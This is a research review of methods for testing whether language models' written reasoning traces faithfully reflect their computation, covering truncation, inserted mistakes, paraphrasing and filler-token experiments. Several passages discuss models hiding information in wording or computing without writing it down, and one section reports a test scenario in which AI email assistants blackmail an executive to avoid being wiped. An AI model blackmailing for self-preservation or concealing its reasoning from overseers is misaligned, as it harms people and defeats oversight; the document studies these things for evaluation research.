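Without interference, this copy solved 97.3% of the problems. The copy that only listed operations solved 58.7%, barely more than the 56.4% for a copy trained to answer without reasoning. When each operation had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random one, the operations-only copy did better, with 428 correct answers to the first copy's 190. By Nadgir and colleagues' figures, about 340 of those 428 answers came from traces that contained a random operation, compared with about 65 of the 190.

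The second copy was more robust because its listed operations had little to do with its answers. Up to 35% of its correct answers followed incorrect reasoning, compared with at most 3% for the first copy. Qwen3-8B after adversarial training and this equation solver would both keep their answers in a mistake-insertion test, Qwen3-8B apparently because it checks its reasoning and the solver because it hardly uses its reasoning. To tell such cases apart, a tester has to read the regenerated text and report separately how often the model followed the mistake, stated a correction, or reached its original answer without stating one.

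Another option is to prevent the repair. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the experimenters corrupt one step, delete the later ones and measure the model's preference for the correct answer without letting it write any more. Let L be the margin by which the model's raw score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the best wrong one. The paper's measure is:

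NLDD = 100 × (L_clean − L_corrupt) / |L_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD ("normalized logit difference decay") is 75%. The paper also divides both margins by a constant that describes the spread of the model's scores, but the constant cancels out of this ratio. On a set of logic problems, NLDD averaged 84.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and −52.5 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma was 99% accurate on these problems, and its margin in favor of the correct answer grew when the experimenters damaged the trace.

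This version avoids both regeneration and repair, but the clean margin seems to come from the complete trace, while the corrupted trace contains an error and lacks its later steps. Either difference could lower the margin. Deleting the same steps from the clean trace would show how much the error contributes.

### Rewording the trace

A trace could influence the answer and still mislead its readers if the useful information were in its wording or punctuation instead of its stated argument. Lanham and colleagues suggest that training might encourage this. A model rewarded for correct answers but implicitly penalised for length might learn to pack information into its phrasing, and a model penalised for certain kinds of reasoning might learn to disguise them. Paraphrasing the trace should remove information hidden this way while leaving the argument intact.

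A language model rewrote the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, with an instruction to convey "exactly the same information". The paraphraser never saw the question. If it had, it could have added its own reasoning that led to the correct answer, which might have kept accuracy high. The tested model then continued the trace from each paraphrased beginning and gave its answer.

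Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each trace because the model almost always states its answer in the last steps. A paraphrase of the whole trace would usually repeat that answer, and the tested model could copy it. They made accuracy the main score because they wanted to know whether the wording of the reasoning explained why it improves accuracy. If it did, the model should answer less accurately with paraphrased traces than with the originals.

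Accuracy hardly changed on almost all the tasks, no matter how many sentences were reworded. The researchers also measured how often the answer stayed the same. They expected that if the wording carried a code, a paraphrase that stopped in the middle would disrupt it, so agreement would stay flat or fall as they reworded more sentences. Instead, agreement mostly rose smoothly. AQuA and LogiQA were slight exceptions, with flatter curves early in their six-sentence traces.

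This is reasonable evidence that little of the model's accuracy depended on its wording. It is weaker evidence about individual answers, because paraphrasing could turn some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right without changing the average. The test would also fail to detect any code that survives rewording, such as one based on the order of the statements. The model also writes the end of the trace itself, so it could restore some of what the paraphrase removed.

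Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, paraphrased the last steps of each trace instead of the first and treated high agreement as a sign of faithful reasoning. This change brings back the problem with copied answers. Agreement may be high simply because the paraphrased ending still contains the answer. Results from this version aren't comparable with those of the 2023 test.

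Paraphrasing no longer looks harmless with reasoning models. It lowered correctness more consistently than any other edit that von Recum and colleagues tried, even though they checked 100 paraphrases by hand to confirm that the meaning was the same. A change in style explains this more simply than information hidden in the wording, which the logic of the 2023 test would suggest. The paraphraser removed remarks such as "let me check", and the models continued in the more confident style. Doubt appeared in 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased text and 7.6% of those that followed, compared with 15.3% normally. Seven of nine models also wrote shorter traces, by between 22% and 62%.

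In a further experiment on logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the edit. This raised the share of problems on which the models were robust by 3 percentage points when they had paraphrased the first 10% of the trace, but by only 0.2 points when they had paraphrased 90%. The result gives some support to the idea that the missing doubt caused the errors, at least early in the trace. Expressions of doubt are readable, so a tester who sees accuracy fall after a paraphrase should check whether the paraphrase removed them before suspecting a hidden code.

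### Replacing the trace with dots

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results. A longer trace might therefore improve answers even if its content were irrelevant. In that case the model would be doing useful computation that it didn't write down, and an overseer would learn little from the trace about how the model got its answer.

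Lanham and colleagues tested whether length alone explains the benefit of reasoning by replacing the whole trace with repetitions of a single token, a space followed by three full stops, and asking the model for the answer. They varied the number of tokens in steps of five, from zero up to the length of the longest of the 100 traces for any question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task as they added tokens, and it fell slightly with longer strings on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

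Lanham and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have fallen because long rows of dots were outside the model's training distribution. If so, the unfamiliar input could have offset a gain from the extra computation. The experiment showed that these dots didn't help this model, but it didn't rule out a benefit from unstated computation when the model was writing ordinary sentences.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. But it warned that larger models might differ, because the failure could reflect either a basic limit of transformers or the scale of the models at the time. Results from 2025 and 2026 favour the second explanation.

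### Filler in newer models

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler gave gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on MMLU and ARC, two of the benchmarks where Lanham and colleagues had found none. The type of filler made a large difference. More than 64 copies of the padding token, a symbol normally used to make inputs the same length, severely reduced accuracy in three of the four models. With 256 copies, Llama 3.1 8B still did much better than its baseline.

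Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, on problems with a known intermediate result. One question asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93, so the model has to recall 35 before it can add. The prompt consisted of the question, the filler and a request for the answer. These are some of the changes in accuracy:

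| Task | Model | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Sum of two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 35 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

On the one-fact task, filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet in order worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences did roughly 10 points worse. Filler before the question gave no benefit, which makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question. With filler, a large Qwen 3 model improved slightly on a letter puzzle but not on addition.

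Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model computes anything at the dots, so Brauer and colleagues also tested the model's internal values there. They took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. For each pair, they recorded the values at the dots while the model answered the first question, then inserted them at the dots while it answered the second. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so the internal values must have carried information about the first question.

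However, filler can also help for other reasons. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 points, depending on the model, task and filler. With Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, some filler improved accuracy even when the experimenters blocked it from drawing on any earlier text, so the model couldn't have been working on the question at those positions. The extra tokens may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or just the position of the answer.

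Their results also support Lanham and colleagues' remark about unfamiliar input. Many kinds of filler, including random numbers and the digits of pi, made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt contained no examples. The same kinds raised its accuracy when the prompt contained ten solved examples that included filler. Brauer and colleagues also put filler in their five examples, whereas the 2023 prompt had no examples. The newer models may be better at using filler, but part of the difference from the 2023 results could come from the prompt.

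Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore try several kinds of filler, with and without examples, and compare the largest accuracy gain with the gain from an ordinary trace. If accuracy is 31% with no trace, 61% with filler and 95% with a written trace, filler adds 30 points and the written trace adds 64. This doesn't prove that 30 points of the written trace's benefit come from hidden computation, because the model may work differently when it has real text to use. But if a trace improves accuracy no more than filler does, there is little reason to think that its content matters.

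The tester should also read the outputs when accuracy falls. Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of the multiplication questions correctly with ten examples and no filler, but almost none when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. Baherwani and colleagues found that it had often written at length instead of giving the required short answer, so the low scores came mostly from answers in the wrong format.

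## Whether an edited trace is unfamiliar to the model

An edited reasoning trace may be as unfamiliar to a language model as a text with missing words is to a classifier, and this can make the trace seem more or less important than it was. It seems more important if the unfamiliar edit changes an answer that had little to do with the original text, and less important if the model ignores a sentence that doesn't fit.

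### From a cut trace to a row of dots

Truncation is the least unfamiliar of these edits to the model, because every remaining word is the model's own, in its original order. Only the request for an immediate answer is unusual. Lanham and colleagues make the same request after the full trace, so its wording can't explain a difference between the two answers, though its timing might. Swaroop and colleagues included truncation in their evaluation of LIFT because it adds no invented text that could produce artefacts.

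Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy otherwise. A mistake written by another model is usually off-policy, even if it is fluent. The position of the mistake also matters. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that put a wrong first step inside the markers that enclose a model's reasoning, so that the model would treat the step as its own. Accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%. The results departed from this pattern where the format didn't allow the step to go inside the markers.

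Changing a middle step while keeping the later ones can also leave those later steps referring to something that is no longer there. Swaroop and colleagues replaced steps in two ways, once keeping the later steps and once having the model rewrite them. They consider keeping the later steps more conservative, and it usually gave lower scores. But on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Mistral-7B scored 2.05 with the old steps kept, meaning the original answer became about 7.8 times less likely, and 1.04 with new ones, meaning it became about 2.8 times less likely. The model may have needed the missing content, or the contradiction between the new step and the old ones may have lowered the probability by itself.

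A very high score can mean that the edited trace is incoherent. LIFT replaces a step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject area, rewritten in the style of the trace. When Swaroop and colleagues selected training data, they discarded traces that scored above 8, which means the answer had become about 3,000 times less likely, because these traces were typically incoherent. In traces that scored below 0.5, the model typically ignored or corrected the new step. A tester who averages scores over all steps should read the highest-scoring traces before treating them as the most faithful.

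Rows of dots are the least familiar replacement, since ordinary text almost never has a hundred dots between a question and its answer. This unfamiliarity may have hidden a benefit in the 2023 test, but it is less likely to explain the gains in newer models.

### Whether broad training answers the objection

Hase and colleagues argued that when training has not taught a model how to respond to an input, its starting weights and random seed influence the response. Their models were text classifiers trained on one task. It is less clear that the argument applies to a language model trained on a large share of the text on the internet.

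One view is that edited traces are mostly familiar to the model, because its training text contains worked solutions with errors, drafts with corrections and arguments that stop halfway. The model therefore learned from data how to continue after a wrong multiplication, even if it would not have made that error itself. On this view, mistake insertion measures learned behaviour, which is what people expect a faithfulness score to reflect.

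The other answer is that the later stages of training matter more. For a fine-tuned model, Hase and colleagues define an unfamiliar input relative to the fine-tuning data. BERT had seen many mask tokens in its general training, yet their fine-tuned BERT models handled masked text much better after counterfactual training, which mixes damaged copies into the training data. Reasoning models get much of their later training on traces they wrote themselves, so a sentence that is common on the internet may still be rare in the model's own traces. Von Recum and colleagues found that a model wrote "Wait" even after a correct step from another model, which fits this explanation.

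The second answer seems more convincing for edits inside a reasoning model's trace. These edits put familiar words in an unfamiliar situation, and the tester usually wants to know how the model uses its own reasoning. Training a large model ten times to measure the influence of the seed is impractical, but the tester can instead write the same mistake in several ways and compare the results. If the score varies widely, it depends on more than the content of the mistake.

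### Letting the model write the alternative

Macar and colleagues avoid foreign text by resampling. They cut a trace just before a chosen sentence and have the model write many new continuations from that point. The model could have produced each continuation without interference. They then compare the outcomes of continuations that begin with a different idea with the outcomes when the original sentence is present.

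In their main test case, the model acts as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The emails show that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

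They define the importance of sentence Sᵢ as:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the outcome with the original sentence, Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes in its place, and A′ is the outcome after that replacement. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the model blackmails Kyle in 80% of continuations with the sentence and 60% without it. The importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. A program compares the meanings of Tᵢ and the original sentence to determine whether they count as different.

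### When the removed step comes back

If a tester deletes the multiplication from the television trace and lets the model continue, the model may do the multiplication again. The answer then stays the same, so the step seems unimportant even though the model always needs it. A similar problem arose in Recursive ROAR with words that could substitute for one another.

Macar and colleagues handle this by following the idea through the trace:

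1. Resample from the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, resample from that sentence and search again.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. The researchers then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

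All kinds of sentence had roughly similar importance under simple resampling, but planning sentences stood out under the stricter measure. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on that measure. In the two-outcome example, that would be a change of only two or three percentage points in the blackmail rate. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues think they are more like later justifications than causes of the blackmail, though they don't treat this as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

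The stricter measure also has a weakness, because it keeps only continuations that lack a certain idea, and these differ from the others in other ways too. A trace that never mentions threatening Kyle is probably one in which the model chose another course of action. Some of the high importance of planning sentences may therefore come from this selection rather than from removing the sentence.

### Foreign sentences against the model's own

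Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's traces, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and picked ones with the intended meaning. They tested the five most important positions in each trace, and random positions gave similar results.

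The off-policy sentences had effects on the final outcome that clustered near zero. The resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The researchers also classified how each insertion affected the nearby text, and repeated this on competition mathematics problems:

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Whistleblowing: no effect (%) | Whistleblowing: plan changed (%) | Maths: no effect (%) | Maths: plan changed (%) |
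|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its course.

In the blackmail columns, models usually responded to foreign sentences. Handwritten ones changed the nearby plan in 64.7% of cases, almost as often as resampled ones, but rarely changed the final outcome, so the models presumably returned to blackmail later in the trace. A tester who read only the text just after an edit would have missed most of the difference between handwritten and resampled sentences.

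Some of the difference may come from relevance instead of familiarity. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could go almost anywhere. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", was a specific objection to the idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write insertions while seeing the model's token probabilities. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence likely word by word was not enough. A fairer comparison would use foreign sentences that are equally specific to the model's plan.

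The mathematics results are less favourable to resampling. Resampled sentences had no effect on the nearby text in 32.3% of cases, the highest share of any source, compared with 9.2% for handwritten sentences. Resampled sentences averaged 3.84 on a separate 0-to-5 scale of effect strength, while the other sources averaged between 3.49 and 3.59. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections may depend less on context. Most corruption tests use mathematics or exam questions, so the blackmail results don't show that those tests have underestimated how much models rely on their traces.

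Single edits can also miss an influence that is spread over a trace. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the opening of each trace to a prompt without the hint, extending it one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations at each length. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the opening grew, with no single decisive sentence. These openings are only mildly off-policy, as the same model wrote them for almost the same prompt, and it did not immediately backtrack from them.

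### Swapping steps between problems

Another way to deal with unfamiliar text is to insert it everywhere and compare the damage. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need the steps they write after settling on an answer. They used a model's internal values to estimate how probable the correct answer was after each step. They called a step "confabulated" if that probability hardly changed during the step and did not match whether the text had already reached the answer.

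They replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem's trace. For comparison, they made the same swap two steps away or at another random step. Over 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points after a swap at the confabulated step, 2.0 points after a swap two steps away and 2.1 points after a random one. Irrelevant text is strange in all three places, so the differences between the drops are better evidence than any single drop. The differences are still small, and comparing the drops may not completely remove the effect of strangeness, because a stray sentence may fit more easily into a closing review than into a calculation.

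When Li and colleagues replaced the confabulated steps, accuracy fell by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, and rose by 9.7 points on a set of puzzles about tracking objects. The average change was close to zero partly because gains and losses cancelled out. These results fit poorly with their conclusion that the models actively ignore the confabulated steps, because accuracy should then have barely changed on either benchmark.

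They used the same paired design to test truncation on 2,088 traces. Cutting at a confabulated step gave accuracy 2.8 points higher than cutting two steps away and 7.8 points higher than cutting at random. All three conditions interrupt the trace, so interruption alone can't explain these differences. The comparison with the nearby cut is more informative, because a random cut may fall before the model has settled on an answer. The difference from the nearby cut again varied by benchmark, from a 10.3-point gain on a planning task to a 4.5-point loss on PrOntoQA.

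### Training the model on cut traces

Counterfactual training has a close counterpart for traces, although its inventors had a different purpose. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, wanted models to answer well when a user or a computing budget stops them early. They start with two copies of a reasoning model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and writes a full trace r and an answer y to a question x. The other, the student, receives only the opening r̄ of that trace, cut at a random point, and learns to give the same answer. The training minimises:

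KL(p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄))

The loss covers only the answer tokens. As in counterfactual training, the model gets used to missing text while the target stays the same.

On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-4B answered 26.3% of questions correctly when the experimenters stopped its reasoning after 128 tokens. After training, it answered 63.5% correctly. The unfamiliar interruption may have caused most of the original failures, but the trained model had probably also completed more of its reasoning by the cutoff. Each model wrote its own trace, and the average length of traces that led to correct answers fell from 783 tokens to 247, so the first 128 tokens were about 16% of a typical original trace and 52% of a typical trace after training. Giving both models the same openings, written by the original model, would separate the two explanations.

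Training also changed performance without truncation. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 0.9 points on GSM8K and by 10.1 points on Dolci, a harder set of mathematics problems. Phi-4-mini-reasoning gained 13.2 points on competition problems. The two larger changes are much greater than the average loss of 0.7 points that Hase and colleagues reported for counterfactual training. A truncation score for the trained model may therefore be a poor guide to the original model.

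A more basic problem is that using this training to make a kind of edit familiar also teaches the model how to respond to it. The training is therefore not a neutral preparation for testing the model's existing habits. Silvestri and Cetin train the model to give the same answer with less of its trace, so it will appear less dependent on its trace in an early answering test. LIFT has the opposite effect. It trains the model on continuations that planted steps have disrupted, and Mistral-7B's average score for such edits on StrategyQA rose from 0.07 to 0.72.

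Developers could train a model to handle missing text from the start, which would avoid changing it later. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. Its training masks anywhere from none to all of the tokens in a passage, so the model learns to represent missing information. A tester can then remove input tokens without producing an unfamiliar input. But this training does not teach the model how to treat a false step that appears to be its own.

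### The missing counterpart to ROAR

ROAR appears to have no exact equivalent for traces. The closest experiments train models on damaged traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), researchers used traces with random digits, missing reasoning keywords, or deleted, inserted or shuffled steps. When they removed every sentence they had identified as containing reasoning keywords, average accuracy was 63%, within 3.3% of training on the intact traces. Changing the order and structure of the steps did far more harm than changing their content.

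*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) describes a smaller version with three-layer networks and arithmetic problems. At one setting, the training data lacked 10% of the intermediate steps, and 10% of the remaining steps each had one token replaced at random. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 95.8% across the damage rates tested.

Both experiments show what a model can learn from imperfect examples, but neither removes the steps ranked most important. To adapt ROAR, a tester could rank the steps of each trace by how much the answer changes when a step is cut, delete the top-ranked steps from every trace, and train a new copy of the model to answer from what remains.

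Accuracy after retraining on edited traces would be hard to interpret. Song and colleagues point out that it depends on how much information the altered input still contains about the correct label. In a trace test, the question always stays in the input, and for a mathematics problem the question determines the answer. A capable retrained model could learn to answer from the question and do well whatever the tester deleted. This is an extreme form of ROAR's redundancy problem, and it would remain even if retraining took little compute.

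### How far each test escapes

Resampling avoids the objection most fully because it adds no foreign text, but it only works when outcomes vary. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for a study of job applications because its decisions varied between runs. If a model solves an arithmetic problem every time, resampling finds no effect for any step, even if the model does the whole calculation in its trace. Resampling also can't test a mistake that the model never makes. It takes a lot of computation too, since a trace of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations at 100 per sentence, while early answering needs 51 short answers. For the job study, Macar and colleagues reduced the computation by resampling once from each sentence in many traces and averaging over sentences with similar meanings.

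Truncation is the better choice for problems with stable answers. Some uncertainty remains about the effect of the interruption, but testers can reduce it by comparing cuts at neighbouring steps. For mistake insertion, von Recum and colleagues' comparison with a correct step controls for much of the inserted text's unfamiliarity. Tests that swap a step and keep the later ones need to use the same irrelevant text at several positions and report results for each benchmark as well as the average. None of these comparisons makes the inserted text natural, so a small effect could still mean that the same idea would have influenced the model more if the model had generated the wording.

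## Whether the test detects reasoning or only the written answer

Many reasoning traces state the answer. The last sentence of the television trace names option D, and a model reading the trace can copy that letter without following the multiplication. If a tester corrupts the last sentence and the answer changes, the model evidently used that sentence, but the result doesn't show whether it used the other three.

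### Rationales that give away the label

The older tests had the same problem, which researchers call label leakage. A rationale leaks the label when it reveals the prediction without giving evidence for it. Yu and colleagues' degenerate selector leaked the label through the position of the word it picked.

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the word-selecting network in a select-then-predict model may in effect determine the label itself and encode it in which words it selects.

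Written explanations can leak more openly, by naming the label. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, dealt with this in tests of whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. An explanation that simply names the output helps a lot but explains nothing. They therefore divided explanations into two groups, according to whether the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone. In each group they measured how much the explanation improved the observer's accuracy when the observer also had the input, and then averaged the two gains:

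LAS = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for other explanations) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 40 points, while the other 20 improve it by 5. The ordinary average is 33 points, but the adjusted score is 22.5. The adjustment keeps the leaking group's larger size from affecting the score, although that group still gets half the weight.

A trace that ends by naming its answer would usually belong to the leaking group. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each trace in their paraphrase test to avoid this problem. Their mistake-insertion test is also partly protected, because the model rewrites everything after the mistake. The model may still copy its answer from the new last sentence, but that sentence follows from reasoning it wrote after the mistake. The problem is most serious when a tester corrupts part of a finished trace and doesn't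 let the model rewrite the rest.

### Corrupting a solution with and without its answer line

Gabriel Garcia, an independent researcher, measured this effect in *The Last Word Often Wins*, a preprint from May 2026. The main experiments used arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and their supplied worked solutions, which typically end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia corrupted one third of each solution at a time by adding one to numbers and swapping operations such as plus and minus. Corrupting the last third would also change "The answer is 24" to "The answer is 25".

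Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, then read the problem and the solution and gave its answer. These are its accuracy scores:

| Corrupted part | Answer line present (%) | Answer line removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| First third | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Middle third | 97.0 | 89.7 |
| Last third | 21.0 | 92.0 |

Corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points when the answer line was present, but by only 4 points when it was removed. A tester who used only the original solutions would conclude that the last steps contain the important reasoning. Without the answer line, the middle third matters slightly more than the last. The paper describes this as a comparison on 300 matched problems, but its detailed results give the 76-point loss for a set of 100.

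The model used the solution even though the losses in the right-hand column are small. It solved only 6% of the problems from the question alone, so the solution raised accuracy by about 90 points even without an answer line. The losses are probably small because the model can use one part of the solution to make up for damage to another. If the final calculation is wrong, the model can redo it from the earlier results, and if the middle is wrong, the correct final result may still be in the last third. Garcia removed only the closing answer sentence, so the same number could remain in the last calculation.

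The next experiment combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines, using 300 problems per combination for the smaller model and 150 for the larger:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 98.7 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

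The answer line clearly had more influence than the reasoning, but the paper's estimate that corrupting the reasoning lowers scores by only 1 to 5 points comes from the rows with a correct answer line, which the model can copy. With a wrong answer line, corrupting the reasoning lowered the smaller model's score by 38 points and the larger model's by about 31. The reasoning therefore did affect the answer, but most of that effect didn't show up when the answer line was correct.

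### Which models follow a wrong answer line

When Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line, the model repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 problems. For larger models in the same family, tested on 100 problems each, the rate fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest model could solve 30 of its 100 problems without being shown a solution, but it followed the wrong line in only one of the other 70. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, followed the wrong line in 30% of cases, so size isn't the only factor.

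The paper's headline figure for the 7-billion-parameter model is 100%, not 59%. It comes from a different set of 200 problems with a more strongly worded ending, and it includes answers that differed from the wrong number only by a stray minus sign. Counting only exact matches gives 30%. The model never gave the correct answer in that test.

When Qwen 2.5-3B was given 147 of its own correct solutions with a wrong answer line added, it followed the wrong answer in 69% of cases, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on someone else having written the solution. Training to follow instructions doesn't seem to be the cause either. The 7-billion-parameter base model, which had not had this training, followed the wrong line in 90% of problems, compared with 59% for the trained version.

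The position of the wrong answer matters a great deal. When Garcia moved it to a "Context:" header before the question, the 7-billion-parameter model followed it in only 2% of problems. The end position alone did not produce the effect. In another run, replacing the wrong answer with a neutral closing sentence reduced the rate from 32% to zero.

### Signs that the other steps matter

Garcia also applied early answering to traces that Qwen 2.5-3B wrote for 200 problems. The model answered correctly 1.5% of the time with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full trace. It evidently needed the steps to reach an answer, even though it relied heavily on the answer line when reading a finished solution. A corruption test that keeps the answer line could miss this, because it measures how the model reads a trace rather than how it wrote it.

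Another experiment used 60 artificial problems whose solutions define the necessary quantities at the start and don't restate the answer at the end. Phi-3-mini solved 80% of them with the intact solution, 70% with the last third corrupted and 3.3% with the first third corrupted. The first third of these solutions contains the quantities for the calculation, not the answer, so the result suggests that a corruption test can detect information the model needs when there is no answer line to copy. Garcia cites the contrast with GSM8K as evidence that corruption tests detect the answer text wherever it appears, but the result supports that claim less well.

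Two results for Qwen3-8B are hard to reconcile. When allowed to reason before answering, it lost no accuracy whichever third of the solution Garcia corrupted, even with the answer line present. Yet in the conflicting-answer test, it followed the wrong answer line in 73% of problems. The corruption results for the 32-billion-parameter model come only from solutions without an answer line, so they can't show how much the line would have affected it.

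The paper also presents its main comparison as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' GSM8K protocol. But the comparison doesn't overturn their results, because the tasks differ and the model doesn't rewrite the solution after the corruption.

One author ran all these experiments, using open models and mostly a single dataset. The effect also appeared on 150 common-sense questions with verbal answers, where corrupting the last step lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 82% to 29%, while corrupting the step before it had no measurable effect. The experiments don't show whether much larger models behave the same way.

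### Swapping the answer in factual questions

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) used questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that require combining facts from several passages. They took questions that four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had answered correctly, then edited each model's own trace while leaving all the passages in the prompt.

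One edit replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. This made 39.9% to 63.6% of the answers wrong, depending on the model and dataset, and in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. The other edit deleted the step that most resembled a sentence of the required evidence, and it made only 5.4% to 16.3% of the answers wrong.

As a control, a small model reworded each trace while keeping its names and numbers. Rewording alone broke only about 1% to 5% of the answers, so the change in wording can't explain the effect of the swap. The control is weak for the largest model because most of the paraphrases of its traces failed a check that the names and numbers were still there, leaving only 118 questions from HotpotQA and 44 from MuSiQue.

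The swap and the deletion aren't equivalent, though. The swap adds false information, while the deletion only removes something and leaves the stated answer in place. Swapping a name in an intermediate step would have been a closer comparison. Li and colleagues provide a fairer one in another experiment, where they gave two of the models either the last line of the trace or everything except the last line. These are the percentages of answers that matched the correct answer exactly:

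| Supplied text | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 48.0 | 29.9 | 53.1 | 35.9 |
| Last line only | 46.0 | 30.0 | 52.2 | 34.7 |
| All but the last line | 42.1 | 21.4 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| No trace | 41.8 | 18.2 | 43.7 | 25.6 |

The last line alone was almost as useful as the whole trace for both models. For the larger model, however, the trace without its last line still provided about two thirds of the benefit. A tester who tried only the last line would wrongly conclude that the earlier steps contained nothing useful.

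Unlike in Garcia's experiments, the effect remained large at 32 billion parameters, where the swap broke 39.9% of answers on HotpotQA and 46.9% on MuSiQue. This may be because the swap is harder to detect. A wrong line after a correct calculation contradicts the steps just before it, which a capable model can notice. The swap replaces the correct answer within the trace, so the model has to check the passages to find the error.

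The test's result also depends on how the tester asks for the answer. Li and colleagues produced two versions of the evidence for each question, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and paired a trace written from one version with the evidence from the other. When Qwen3-14B continued from the trace as its own thinking, its answer matched the evidence in 14.1% of the conflicting HotpotQA cases. When a new request contained the trace followed by the evidence, the figure was 60.1%. Putting the evidence before the trace reduced it to 28.8%, so again whatever came last had more influence.

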